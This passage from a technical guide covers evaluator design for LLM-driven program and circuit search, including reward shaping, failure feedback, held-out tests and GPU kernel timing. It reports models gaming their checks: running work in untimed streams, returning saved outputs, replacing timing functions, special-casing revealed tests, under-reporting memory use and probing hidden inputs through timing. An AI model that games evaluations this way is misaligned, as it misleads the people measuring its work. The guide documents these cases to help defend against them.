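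Under the strict designs, groups without a valid circuit caused no update. The model's outputs stayed as varied as they were at the start until it happened to write a valid circuit, which took between 13 and 189 steps. Training then reinforced that circuit.

This is good evidence that the trap exists, but weaker evidence of how often to expect it. Guo and Pan ran each design only twice, and five similar targets account for the whole gap. None of the five was in the held-out set, where the model trained with partial credit solved six of the eight targets, about as well as the others did. Three training targets from a related spin model stayed unsolved under every design, including the strict ones.

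Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, studied partial credit on ordinary programming problems, with three models and 16 attempts at each problem per training step. They compared a partial-credit reward, equal to the share of tests passed, with a strict reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In the main experiment, partial credit led to faster progress at first, but the final models solved almost the same share of problems on a single attempt, 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% with the strict reward. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained on the strict reward solved 57.6%, compared with 55.6% for the model trained on partial credit.

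They traced this to the share of tests passed, which can be higher for a program with the wrong approach than for one that needs only a small fix. On one problem, a program with the wrong approach passed 84% of the tests before running out of time on the larger ones, while a program with the right approach and a small logical error passed none. Li and colleagues had a language model sort failed attempts into those that a small fix could repair and those that needed a different approach. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds (36.5%), the best program that needed a different approach passed more tests than the best repairable one.

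Michalewicz quotes an older finding that penalties based on the distance from a valid solution work better than penalties based on the number of violated constraints. The share of tests passed is also a count, like the number of violated constraints. Measuring distance isn't always enough, though, because fidelity is a distance measure and still led Guo and Pan's model into the trap.

Rewards for intermediate steps have a similar weakness. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a Python program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. Passing tests adds at most 0.4, so a program that prints a single word gets 60% of the full reward. *Kevin* tried rewarding GPU kernels for compiling or running, and the model began to produce kernels that did only that. The paper's final reward was 0 for an incorrect kernel and 0.3 plus the speed-up for a correct one.

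### When partial credit still helps

A model that never succeeds cannot learn from a reward for success alone. In an earlier experiment, Guo and Pan asked for circuits in a different format, and none of 336 circuits from the untrained model was valid. The strict rewards had no effect because 99.9% of the groups had identical rewards. Rewards for invalid circuits taught the model the format, and the share of readable circuits rose from 45% to about 80%. But their fidelity stayed at 0.11–0.12, so the model hadn't learned the task. A new prompt got training started by letting the model build circuits in Python, which raised the initial share of valid circuits to 7%.

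Li and colleagues tried a compromise, giving partial credit for the first third of training and then switching to the strict reward. The final results were close to those from using the strict reward throughout, with 40.6% of problems solved in one attempt and 57.8% in 16. Switching avoided the loss but brought no lasting gain, at least for models that could already solve some of the problems.

*Kevin* credits failed kernels in a way that relies less on guessing how close they are to being correct. The model gets several turns to improve a kernel, and the reward for each turn is its own score plus 0.4 times the next score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. If the first kernel is wrong and the second is correct with no speed-up, the second scores 1.3, and the first turn gets 0.4 × 1.3, or 0.52. A wrong kernel gets a reward only if it leads to a correct one. Training on single turns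 had stalled, partly because kernels that needed only a small fix got 0. Training on several turns raised the average speed-up from 0.85 to 1.10 times the baseline, though the share of tasks solved was 82% in both cases. Some of the gain may come from practice at revising code, since the test also allowed several turns.

Partial credit is less risky in a search with a fixed model, because a misleading near miss takes up space in the database and wastes some attempts but cannot change how the model writes. KernelPro keeps failed kernels in its tree, has the model try to repair them, and abandons each one after three failed repairs. On one KernelBench task, the first working kernel came after 43 consecutive failures. It ran at 0.75 times the baseline's speed, and two revisions brought it to 2.79 times. That first working kernel may not have come from a repair, because KernelPro also writes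 kernels from scratch, but a search that had stopped after a few dozen failures would have found no working kernel.

### When only the hacks score

Penalising invalid candidates has no effect on those that the evaluator accepts as valid. In *Kevin*'s early experiments, a smaller model often produced programs that called or copied the PyTorch reference instead of containing a new kernel. The model rarely wrote a correct kernel, so these hacks were probably the only candidates with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation reinforced them strongly.

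*Kevin* used 16 candidates per task in single-turn training. If 15 get 0 and one gets a positive reward, the formula gives that one an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, whatever the reward's size. A lone candidate that copies the reference, with no speed-up, therefore gets the same advantage as a real breakthrough would. If half the group had succeeded with equal rewards, each success would have an advantage of only 1, so a hack has the most influence on the tasks that the model cannot solve.

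*Kevin* responded by switching to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, which could earn rewards without hacking. This reduced the problem but did not end it. On tasks with several operations, this model rewrote only the easy ones and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch, so the evaluator had to give 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's functions for the computation.

Many hacks are harder to recognise than a call to PyTorch, and a detector will miss some. Suppose most honest attempts fail and get 0, a hack that escapes detection gets 1, and the detector catches 90% of hacks. If a caught hack also gets 0, hacking still scores 0.1 on average, which is more than an honest failure. Penalising caught hacks by more than 0.11 makes hacking score less than an honest failure on average. If the detector catches only half of hacks, the penalty has to exceed 1.

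Another option is to remove flagged candidates from the group before calculating the advantages. The only hacks left are then those the detector missed, which get the full reward, so nothing in the update discourages hacking. However, if the detector flags a correct program by mistake, removal only wastes that program, while a penalty trains the model not to write programs like it. Penalties therefore suit a detector with few false alarms. If false alarms are common, it is safer to use the detector to remove candidates or to choose which ones a person should inspect.

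### What invalid proposals cost

An invalid candidate uses a call to the model even if the evaluator rejects it at once. If a share v of proposals is valid, a search needs 1/v proposals on average for each valid one. Magellan's switch to templates cut this number from about 2.9 to 1.15. At ShinkaEvolve's cost of roughly 19 cents per trial, that would reduce the cost of each valid program from 54 to 22 cents.

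The evaluator can limit the remaining compute spent on invalid candidates by running quick checks first. Google Cloud's architecture stops at the first failed code check, before running any tests, and KernelPro collects detailed hardware measurements only for correct kernels.

When a request is repeated until the model returns something valid, the record shows only successes, so the invalid attempts are easy to overlook. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari count every proposal, valid or not, when they compare evolutionary search with simply asking the model for new programs. When a proposal fails in their search, the log records the failure and the parent keeps the place in the population that the new program would have taken.

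## Deciding what the generator is told about its failures

A penalty score doesn't show how to repair a candidate. In the three-qubit layout example, if the evaluator returns −10,000 for two invalid schedules, (ab, bc, ac) and (ab, bc, ab), the generator gets no information about which rule each one broke.

A valid candidate's score also leaves out a lot. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Quantum Software Automation* that the usual loop gives the model only source code and a final reward, so it is hard to work out why a change helped or hurt. Their system adds a summary of the test circuits and snapshots of intermediate states from the candidate's run. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* recommends returning each part of a combined score as text, to show the model which part improved and which got worse.

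### Five levels of detail

An evaluator can report a failure in more or less detail. For the schedule ab, bc, ac, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the generator sees |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Invalid |
| Type of failure | Two qubits interacted without being adjacent |
| Rule and place | Interaction ac, third in the schedule: a is at site 1 and c is at site 3 |
| Failing input and expected output | The line a, b, c with the pairs ab, bc and ac, and a valid schedule with one SWAP |
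| Source of the evaluator | The code that replays the schedule and applies every rule |

The most useful level of feedback depends on the check. A replay can always report which rule was broken and where, without needing an expected output. A test that compares a GPU kernel with a reference can usually show only which numbers are wrong, so the failing input may be the most useful feedback it can give.

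Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* calls for specific, actionable and concise feedback, and gives "evaluation failed" as an example of what to avoid.

### Qubrio

*Qubrio* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a quantum compiler built around reports of which rule a schedule broke and where. Language models write the schedules directly, for computers that use single atoms as qubits. Fixed traps hold the atoms in a grid, and mobile traps carry some atoms to others. The mobile traps form rows and columns that can spread out or move closer together but must never cross.

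The system divides a circuit into stages of simultaneous two-qubit gates. For each stage, a placement agent assigns every qubit to a trap, and a routing agent plans the moves. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, checks each answer. For placements, it looks for three faults:

- Collision: two qubits are in the same trap.
- Adjacency: two qubits that have to interact are too far apart.
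- Crosstalk: two qubits that should not interact are close enough to do so.

The report lists the two qubits involved and their traps. While any collisions remain, it lists only those. It then lists adjacency and crosstalk faults together, because fixing one kind can cause the other. A model that sees only the adjacency faults may pack the qubits closer and cause crosstalk. If the next report shows only the crosstalk, the model may spread them out again and undo the first repair. Ruan and colleagues say that separate reports make the model oscillate in this way, while the joint report lets it look for a placement that satisfies both rules.

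Reports on routes also give the step where the fault occurs. A collision at step 2 suggests that the atoms' early moves are wrong, while one at the last step affects only the final approach. The model can then change the faulty moves and keep the rest. Without the step number, it often starts the whole route again, according to Ruan and colleagues.

The system allows up to ten rounds of correction and includes the history of failed attempts in the prompt. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.4, needed an average of 1 to 1.3 retries for placement and 2 to 3 for routing, depending on the circuit.

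#### Splitting the loss of fidelity

Once a schedule is valid, a third agent tries to improve its route. A simulator reports the running time and the fidelity, which here means the probability that the circuit runs without an error. It also reports how much of the avoidable loss of fidelity comes from transfers between fixed and mobile traps, each of which carries a small risk, and how much comes from decoherence, in which qubits lose their quantum state over time.

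An example with Qubrio's hardware figures shows why the split matters. Each transfer keeps 99.9% of the fidelity, and each qubit loses a share equal to the running time divided by 1.5 seconds. For 20 qubits, two schedules with the same gates might compare like this:

| | Current schedule | Proposed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Transfers | 50 | 100 |
| Factor for transfers | 0.951 | 0.905 |
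| Factor for decoherence | 0.923 | 0.948 |
| Product of the two | 0.878 | 0.858 |

The proposed schedule is faster but has lower fidelity. Given only those two results, the model might treat speed as the cause and slow the schedule down, which would increase decoherence and lower fidelity further. The separate factors show that the extra transfers caused the loss, so the model should look for a fast route with fewer transfers.

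Qubrio accepts a change only if it improves running time or fidelity without making the other worse. It would therefore reject the proposed schedule but still include the diagnosis in the next prompt as a warning. The agent is also not allowed to change where the atoms end up, and the routing check replays every new version before the simulator scores it.

#### What the ablations measure

Ruan and colleagues removed parts of the system and ran it on four circuits. Without the verifier, it produced no valid schedule for two of them, and its schedules for the other two took 2.4 times as long as the full system's. A version that kept the verifier but merged placement and routing into one agent produced valid schedules for all four. Schedules took 1.7 times as long with no rounds of optimisation as with nine, and five rounds gave most of the gain.

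This is good evidence for putting a verifier in the loop, but it doesn't show how much the detail in the feedback matters. None of the ablations compares the full reports with a plain "invalid", or the split fidelity with a single number. The ideas about oscillation and misdirected repairs are plausible, but Ruan and colleagues do not measure either effect separately.

Qubrio can also safely give so much detail because the schedule is the final product, so a fix that works only for this circuit is enough. When a model writes a compiler instead, the compiler must also work on circuits that are not among the tests.

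### More rounds of feedback do not always help

*StabilizerBench* (Paz, Tarta and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents perform when they can check their work more often. The benchmark covers 192 quantum error-correcting codes with up to 196 qubits. A list of Pauli strings called generators defines each code. One task is to write a circuit that prepares a state of the code, and the circuit is correct if and only if its output satisfies every generator. The checking tool tests this exactly and returns a pass or fail for each generator.

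In another task, the agent gets a correct circuit and has to make it cheaper. The tool then also reports the number of two-qubit gates, the depth, and whether the new circuit improves on the old one. With a limit of 15 minutes per circuit, the agents succeeded on these shares of the codes:

| Task and model | One check | Up to 15 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing a state, Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.7% | 72.9% |
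| Preparing a state, GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Preparing a state, Gemini 3 Pro | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| Optimising a circuit, Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% | 72.9% |
| Optimising a circuit, GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 71.9% |

Paz and colleagues attribute the drop in state preparation to the time agents spent correcting themselves. This task has standard algorithms, and an agent that works through one carefully may need only one check. The list of failed generators also doesn't show which gate is wrong. In optimisation, by contrast, an agent can try one change at a time and immediately see whether the circuit is still valid and whether it has improved.

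The experiment varied how often the agents got feedback, not how detailed it was. Another comparison in the paper suggests that extra text can lower scores. On state preparation, prompts with only the essentials scored more than twice as high as prompts with hints about algorithms and strict rules for using the tool.

### How a revealed test becomes a special case

A detail that helps the generator repair a fault can also help it fit the test. Suppose a machine runs four jobs at a time, and a program must calculate how many batches n jobs need. The correct answer is n/4 rounded up, but the program rounds down. The evaluator tests it on 8, 12 and 10 jobs and reports that for n = 10 it returned 2 when the expected answer was 3.

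The generator can respond by fixing the formula, or by adding a line that returns 3 whenever n is 10:

| Program | n = 8 | n = 12 | n = 10 | n = 7, never shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Original candidate | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Candidate with a special case for 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Candidate with the correct formula | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Both repaired programs pass all three tests, so the validity check does not distinguish between them. In a larger program, the general repair is often slower, and the special case then gets the better score. A report such as "the answer is too small when the last batch is not full" would have indicated the right repair without giving the generator an answer to copy. But somebody has to write a check that detects this kind of fault, whereas any test can supply a failing input.

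The special case is wrong for almost three quarters of all values of n, so one new input would probably expose it. A subtler special case, such as one that covers a whole range of sizes seen in the tests, might take many more inputs to expose.

Hiding the failing inputs reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the search still keeps programs that do well on its tests. Wan and colleagues evolved a program for reducing errors in quantum circuits and scored it on a random sample of the available circuits. The final program earned a reward of 0.36 on that sample and −0.08 on the full set. They take this as a sign of overfitting, though part of the gap could be because the sample was easier.

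### Visible tests for repair, held-out tests for promotion

The usual remedy is to show the generator the results of some tests and use others to decide which candidates to keep. *Verilog-Evolve* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) does this for circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. In each of three rounds, a model writes up to five candidates, and the system selects at most one as the starting point for the next round.

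Every check in this system returns a pass or fail, a set of measurements and some text. The score uses only the first two. The text goes into the prompt when the model repairs a candidate, for example as a hint that a number has the wrong bit width. This separation is a sensible precaution for any evaluator, because logs can contain text that the candidate printed, and a candidate could otherwise raise its score by printing "all tests passed".

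For three tasks related to matrix multiplication, Pei and colleagues added randomly generated tests that the model never sees. In each round, the system runs these hidden tests only on the best candidate that passes the visible checks. If that candidate fails, the system keeps the previous version. When the score measured only correctness, the pass rate was 91.7% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones. With only three tasks, the size of this gap means little, but it shows that visible tests alone would have let some faults through.

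The generator may still be able to infer whether a candidate passed the hidden tests, because the next round starts from either that candidate or the old version. Three rounds give it at most three yes-or-no answers, but over thousands of rounds candidates could gradually come to fit the hidden tests too. Tests that decide promotion also steer the search, so they are not strictly a held-out workload. A long search therefore needs another set of tests that nobody uses until the end. Google Cloud likewise tells AlphaEvolve users to validate winners on held-out data after the experiment.

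Another option is to reveal failing inputs freely but use new ones for each decision. A revealed input can stay among the visible tests to help catch the same bug if it returns, but passing it no longer counts as evidence that the program works in general.

### Whether AlphaEvolve passes failure logs to the model

Two pages of Google Cloud's guide to AlphaEvolve seem to conflict on whether the system uses failure logs to guide its search. *Evaluator implementation patterns* tells users to include logs when a program fails validation, but adds that AlphaEvolve does not use them "as a search signal" and that they are useful for later analysis. *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* states that logs and failure details go into future prompts so that the model can learn from its errors.

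The logs reach the model if the evaluator returns them in the field meant for feedback. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* shows that each evaluation has one field for scores and another for "insights", which are short labelled texts. AlphaEvolve selects programs by their scores and adds the insights to later prompts. The first page's remark is therefore correct if "search signal" means the scores used for selection, but misleading if a reader takes it to mean that the model never sees the logs.

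Feedback to the model can also explain why a program is invalid. Google's introductory tutorial uses AlphaEvolve to pack 26 circles into a square. If circles overlap or leave the square, the evaluator returns a score of minus infinity and an insight that explains what went wrong. The model then receives this insight. The API reference similarly recommends a penalty and a descriptive insight for a program that runs out of time.

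So a user who wants to keep something from the generator must leave it out of the insights. A user who read only the first page might put failing held-out inputs in the insights for later analysis and reveal them to the model. Those inputs belong in a separate log on the user's own machine.

The API reference recommends at most ten insights per evaluation and advises users to shorten raw error traces. If a trace contains text that triggers a safety filter, AlphaEvolve can drop the prompt without an error message, and the evaluator may then wait indefinitely for new programs.

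### Showing or hiding the evaluator's source

Google Cloud advises telling the model what went wrong but keeping the scoring code in a file that the model cannot see. By default, AlphaEvolve's prompt contains only the part of the program that the model may change, but Google Cloud highly recommends including the rest of the program for complex tasks. Any scoring code in the same file then becomes visible to the model, even if it is outside the markers around the editable part.

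Crichigno and Flammia take the opposite approach. Their agents can read the frozen evaluator's source, along with every accepted submission and the notes of the agent that wrote it. The encoding verifier also reports every pair of strings that breaks the rule, not just the first. Crichigno and Flammia don't argue for this openness directly, but they say they use exact checks because searches exploit sampled ones. Exact checks also make it much safer to show the code. An agent that reads the layout verifier learns that every interaction must happen exactly once between adjacent qubits, and it can use that knowledge only by writing a schedule that obeys the rule.

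Letting the generator read the source of a sampled test can be more harmful, because the code may reveal which kinds of input the evaluator never tests, the random seed that generates the tests, and exactly how much error the evaluator allows.

Even an exact check can fail if its code is flawed. Zhong and colleagues' agent found its attack on KernelBench's speed-up calculation only when it could read the source, so showing the generator the source is risky without protection. Crichigno and Flammia reduce this risk by running tests before the search and using a sandbox.

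But hiding the verifier's source code cannot replace these measures, since Zhong and colleagues' agents also beat many verifiers that they could not see. Hiding it can also make honest candidates fail because the generator misunderstood a rule that the code would have made clear. And an agent with its own copy of an exact verifier can check its work repeatedly before submitting.

The case for showing the generator the check's source is therefore strongest when the check is exact, its author has tested it thoroughly, and the candidate's code cannot interfere with it. Hiding the source makes more sense when the evaluator samples inputs, allows a tolerance or measures time in the same process as the candidate. The generator's designers can also reasonably attack a copy of the source first, as Zhong and colleagues did, and then hide it from the generator during the search.

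Even when the check is exact, it is worth hiding some test targets from the agents. The synthesis submission that stores its circuits passes on every known target but cannot handle a new one. Crichigno and Flammia note that held-out targets would test the method itself. Only those targets would need to be hidden, and the agents could still read the verifier.

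## Measuring speed and cost so that the number can be trusted

A candidate can pass a perfect validity check and still get a false speed measurement, because the check only covers the output. Many evaluators check the output in one run and measure the time in another, so a candidate can do the work in the first run and skip it in the second. Many also run the candidate in the same process as the timer, where its code can interfere with the timer or the reference program. Zhong and colleagues' agent interfered this way by slowing down KernelBench's reference program.

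Most documented cases come from GPU kernels, which are hard to time correctly even when nothing is trying to fool the timer.

### Work outside the timed stream

A computer's main processor (CPU) puts GPU jobs in a queue called a stream and carries on without waiting for them to finish. The GPU runs the jobs in one stream in order, but it can run jobs from different streams at the same time. To time a kernel, an evaluator usually puts one marker in the default stream before the kernel and another after it, and the GPU records when it reaches each marker.

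If a candidate puts its work in a second stream, the GPU can reach the closing marker before that work is done. Suppose the reference and the candidate both take 5 ms, but the candidate runs in its own stream. The markers might be 0.02 ms apart, and the evaluator would report a speed-up of 250 times. The GPU has finished by the time the evaluator compares the outputs, so the answer is correct. Work on a background CPU thread can go untimed in the same way.

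The evaluator can prevent this by synchronising, which means waiting for every stream to finish before it records the end time. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nvidia, also counts the candidate's threads and bans extra streams. The ban excludes some legitimate kernels that use several streams to overlap their work. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend AI processors, also restricts kernels with several streams until its tools can observe the streams reliably.

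### CUDA-L1

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model to write kernels for KernelBench's 250 tasks, using the measured speed-up as the reward. Of the 250 resulting implementations, 82 ran work on extra streams that the timer did not measure. This produced an apparent average speed-up of about 18 times.

| Speed-up over the reference | First version, July 2025 | Corrected |
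|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Median | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| Maximum | 449 | 120 |

The median changed much less than the mean because most implementations did not use the exploit. A mean almost ten times the median was already a good reason to inspect the fastest kernels.

The false result passed a careful measurement procedure. Each candidate had a GPU to itself and ran alongside the reference for 30 minutes, with the two in random order each round. The system divided the measurements into seven groups and discarded the result if the groups differed too much. Any speed-up above 3 also had to repeat to within 10% on another GPU of the same type. These precautions reduce random error, but the error from extra streams was about the same in every run, so repeating the measurement reproduced it.

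The first version also reported average speed-ups of 13.9 to 19.0 times on five other GPU models, as evidence that the kernels worked well on different hardware. But a flaw in the evaluator's timer affects the measurements on every GPU where the evaluator is used.

The model's prompt already prohibited two hacks seen earlier in training, reusing old results and shrinking the task's dimensions, but it did not mention streams. Li, Sun and colleagues fixed the timer by making it wait for all streams.

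Outside users had also found the missing synchronisation. One commenter on the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1* tested five randomly chosen tasks, corrected the timing, removed PyTorch features that the baseline had not been allowed to use, and found speed-ups below 1.5 times.

### Results saved from an earlier run

Timing requires repeated runs. If every run uses the same input, a candidate can calculate the answer once and return a copy on later runs. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) report in *HPCAgent-Bench* that one program scored a speed-up of 5,309 times on fixed inputs by recognising the input from its memory address and a few of its values. On new inputs, it was 20 times as fast as the baseline.

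An entry that returned a saved answer also reached the top of a public leaderboard for GPU code. It took 1.2 ms, against 7.1 ms for second place, and was later removed. The AI agent that wrote the entry describes what happened in Twinkle's *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports kernels that returned saved outputs after the first run and still passed the correctness checks. The project then added rules against such hacks to every agent's prompt, but this is a weak defence because nobody reviews the kernel code. CUDA-L1's prompt had similar rules, but its model found an exploit they did not cover.

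A better defence is to use new input values in every timed run and check the output of those same runs, so that an answer saved from an earlier run is wrong. Lin and colleagues instead copy the inputs to a new memory address before each timed run, which takes less computation and prevents a candidate from recognising the inputs by their address. The values stay the same during timing, though, so a candidate could recognise those instead. New values are therefore safer if the evaluator can generate them quickly enough.

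Some candidates return an object that looks like an answer but delays the calculation until the evaluator compares it with the reference, after the timer has stopped. Lin and colleagues guard against this by requiring an ordinary array of already computed numbers, as does *CANN Bench*.

Lin and colleagues describe one case that could easily have been an accident. CUDA can record a sequence of GPU jobs and replay it later, which avoids the overhead of launching each job separately. The candidate's kernel ran while the recording was being made, but in the wrong stream, so the recording was empty. The first run left the correct answer in memory, and the timed replays did nothing. Filling the output memory with random values before each timed run, and checking it afterwards, would expose this fault whether or not it was deliberate.

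### Altered timing functions

Python code can replace a function while a program is running, so a candidate in the same process as the evaluator can swap the function that reads the elapsed time for one that returns a smaller number. *CANN Bench* also guards against changes to the synchronisation functions and the profiler, a tool that records what the processor does.

Lin and colleagues compare the memory addresses of the important timing functions before and after the candidate runs. The candidate could evade this check by undoing its changes before it finishes, so keeping the clock in another process is safer.

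*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts the generated kernel into a complete AI framework, such as one that serves a language model to users. A client in a separate process measures the whole system's response time. This measurement includes work on any stream or thread, and the kernel cannot access the client's clock.

Timing the whole system can make a real improvement hard to see. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the response time, making it twice as fast shortens the response by only 2.5%, which could be less than the normal variation between runs. A search gets a clearer signal from timing the kernel alone, and timing the whole system is then a good test of the best kernel it finds.

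### Lower numerical precision

A GPU can calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, partly because it has half as much data to move. A candidate can use this to run faster by converting 32-bit inputs to 16 bits, doing the calculation, and converting the result back. More careful timing won't reveal a problem, because the measured time is correct. Whether the speedup is valid depends on whether the task allows the loss of accuracy.

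Lin and colleagues allow lower-precision computation if the output has the required data type and meets a tight tolerance. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* lets agents use lower precision on tasks specified in 32 bits. Both rules are reasonable, but results obtained under them are not directly comparable.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) measures candidates against a baseline that uses TF32, a faster and less precise way for Nvidia GPUs to multiply 32-bit numbers, so a candidate gains nothing by merely switching to TF32. An evaluator should state the lowest precision it accepts and time the baseline under the same rule.

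### What SOL-ExecBench rejected

Lin and colleagues tested their evaluator by having AI agents optimise its 235 tasks, which come from 124 AI models. In March 2026 they reported rejecting 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter tolerances |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Checking the functions' addresses before and after the run |
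| Work in unrecorded streams | 100 | 2.5% | Synchronising and banning extra streams |
| Saved outputs | 67 | 1.6% | Copying inputs to new addresses |
| Other exploits | 29 | 0.7% | Counting threads, repeating the correctness test on random inputs, reviewing the code |

(The figure of 29 is what remains after the four larger classes, assuming that no submission appears in two of them.)

Lower precision accounts for 44% of the rejections, so the total depends heavily on how strict the tolerance is. Without those cases, 330 rejections remain, or about 8% of submissions. Most of these would have given the evaluator a false running time.

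A language model also reviews the source code of every submission before the submission runs. Some submissions contained compiled machine code stored as text, which a reviewer of the source cannot read. Partly for this reason, a person inspects any kernel that might become a new baseline.

The 14.5% covers only what the checks caught from one set of agents. It could include legitimate kernels, and it excludes any exploits the checks missed. *KernelBench-Verified* gives some idea of how many hacks can remain after checking. Two language models reviewed 453 kernels that had passed hidden correctness tests and beaten the TF32 baseline, and the review confirmed six hacks (1.3%).

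### Speeds that the hardware cannot reach

A GPU can perform only so many operations and move only so much data per second. This gives a minimum running time for each task, often called the speed-of-light bound:

minimum time = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

For example, applying ReLU to 1 GB of numbers means reading 1 GB and writing 1 GB. Nvidia's B200 GPU can move 8 TB per second to and from its main memory, so this takes at least 0.25 ms. If a kernel appears to take 0.05 ms, either the measurement is wrong or the kernel has not done all the work. The evaluator can tell this without knowing how the exploit works.

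The bound catches a false measurement only when the reported speed is impossible. If the reference takes 0.5 ms, any speed-up above 2 times would be suspicious, but if the reference is badly written and takes 5 ms, a false speed-up of 15 times could stay within the bound.

A result beyond the bound also does not prove cheating. Lin and colleagues calculate their bound from the sizes of the arrays, not their values, so it cannot account for a legitimate shortcut that depends on those values. They call a result beyond the bound an "audit signal" and inspect both the kernel and the bound. The bound could also flag the softmax kernel that hard-codes its answer.

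The bound must also assume the fastest arithmetic the task permits. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* calculates it for 16-bit arithmetic, so that kernels using that precision aren't flagged wrongly. It flags a kernel only if its time is more than 10% below the bound, to allow for small measurement errors.

Budanaz and colleagues combine a hardware limit with a second test for implausible speeds and a scan of the source code for suspicious features, such as reading a timer or loading other code at run time. These checks flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions for manual inspection, few enough to be manageable.

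Lin and colleagues use the bound in the score as well. If T is the candidate's time, B the baseline's time and L the bound, then:

score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

With a bound of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. For possible times the score cannot exceed 1, so one enormous speed-up cannot make up for failures on other tasks. But the formula gives 5 for an impossible time of 10 microseconds, and the score grows without limit as the time approaches 0. The evaluator must therefore set aside impossible times before calculating the score.

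### Costs that the candidate reports about itself

Some evaluators don't measure a candidate's resource use and instead rely on a number the candidate supplies. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem from an experiment that used Claude Opus 4.5 to evolve cache eviction policies, which decide what to remove when a cache is full. In libCacheSim, the simulator used to test them, each policy keeps records about every cached object, such as how often a program has used it, and supplies the number of bytes those records take. The simulator uses that number to decide whether another object fits.

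Several policies, including the best one, reported 16 bytes of overhead per object but used up to 40. Their caches could therefore hold more than the memory limit allowed, which raised the share of requests they could answer. This advantage shrinks as objects get larger. With 100-byte objects, a cache of 1,000,000 bytes has room for 7,142 objects if all 40 bytes are counted and 8,620 if only 16 are, which is 21% more. With 4,096-byte objects, the advantage is only about 0.6%.

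Dwivedula and colleagues report in an appendix that all fifty policies from a search had the fault. These policies appeared to improve on a simple first-in, first-out policy by 3–5.1%, which the researchers attribute partly to the under-reporting. In the main text, they report that the best policy improved on the same baseline by 1.2–13.66% after they corrected the accounting by hand. The two sets of figures are not comparable enough to subtract one from the other, so the size of the false gain is unknown.

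The model may simply have failed to update the number when it added more records. Either way, the evaluator could prevent the error by counting the allocated bytes itself, as Crichigno and Flammia's scorer counts the SWAPs in a schedule. Vulcan, the system built by Dwivedula and colleagues, removes the need for a reported number because the model writes only a function that scores the objects, while a library written by the developers stores the records. This also protects the simulator's own data. When Dwivedula and colleagues gave a coding agent access to the whole simulator, four of its ten policies changed internal values they were only supposed to read.

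Even with this restriction, Vulcan's policies had up to half as many cache misses as the baselines on some workloads. A narrower design, in which the model could only choose among eight objects preselected by a standard rule, barely improved on that rule.

### A routine for timing a candidate

The defences above can form one procedure:

1. Run the candidate in its own process on an otherwise idle machine, with the clock and the reference outside its reach. Give it access only to the hardware that the task allows. In Budanaz and colleagues' CPU tests, two programs secretly ran their work on a GPU that had been left visible.
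2. Fix the processor's clock speed, because it otherwise changes with temperature and load. Lin and colleagues lock the B200 at 1,500 MHz.
3. Run the program a few times without timing it. The first runs are often slower because of one-time setup.
4. Before each timed run, create new inputs, fill the output memory with random values, and clear the processor's cache. Data left in the cache by an earlier run could make the next run look faster.
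5. Synchronise all streams before starting the clock and again before stopping it.
6. Check the output of the timed run.
7. Alternate between the candidate and the reference, in random order, so that gradual changes in the machine affect both.
8. Repeat the measurement, and report the median and the spread.
9. Compare the result with the hardware limit, and inspect anything that appears to beat it.

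The evaluator must keep steps 4 and 6 outside the timed interval. It should also use different inputs for the final evaluation than for the scores it returns during the search, because a program's running time can reveal information about hidden inputs. One agent in Budanaz and colleagues' tests submitted programs that slept for a time calculated from the hidden input size, so that it could work out the size from the reported speed-up. The agent gained nothing because the final evaluation used inputs from a different secret seed.

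Evaluators also have to choose what to include in the timing. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* uses a profiler that counts only the time kernels spend on the GPU. This removes a lot of variation, but it would also miss any work that a candidate moved to the CPU. Also measuring total elapsed time would reveal that work.

### Noise and the search for the fastest result

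Even unbiased measurements produce false improvements when a search picks the fastest of many candidates. Suppose 320 candidates are equally fast, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%. The best of them will look about 6% faster than the rest. Averaging 25 independent runs of each candidate cuts the error to 0.4% and the false gain to a little over 1%. Timing the winner again and using only the new measurements removes this bias.

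Such false improvements seem to be common. Budanaz and colleagues cite a study that re-timed programs from four benchmarks 30 times each and found that only 6.11% of the programs labelled as fast were significantly faster than the originals.

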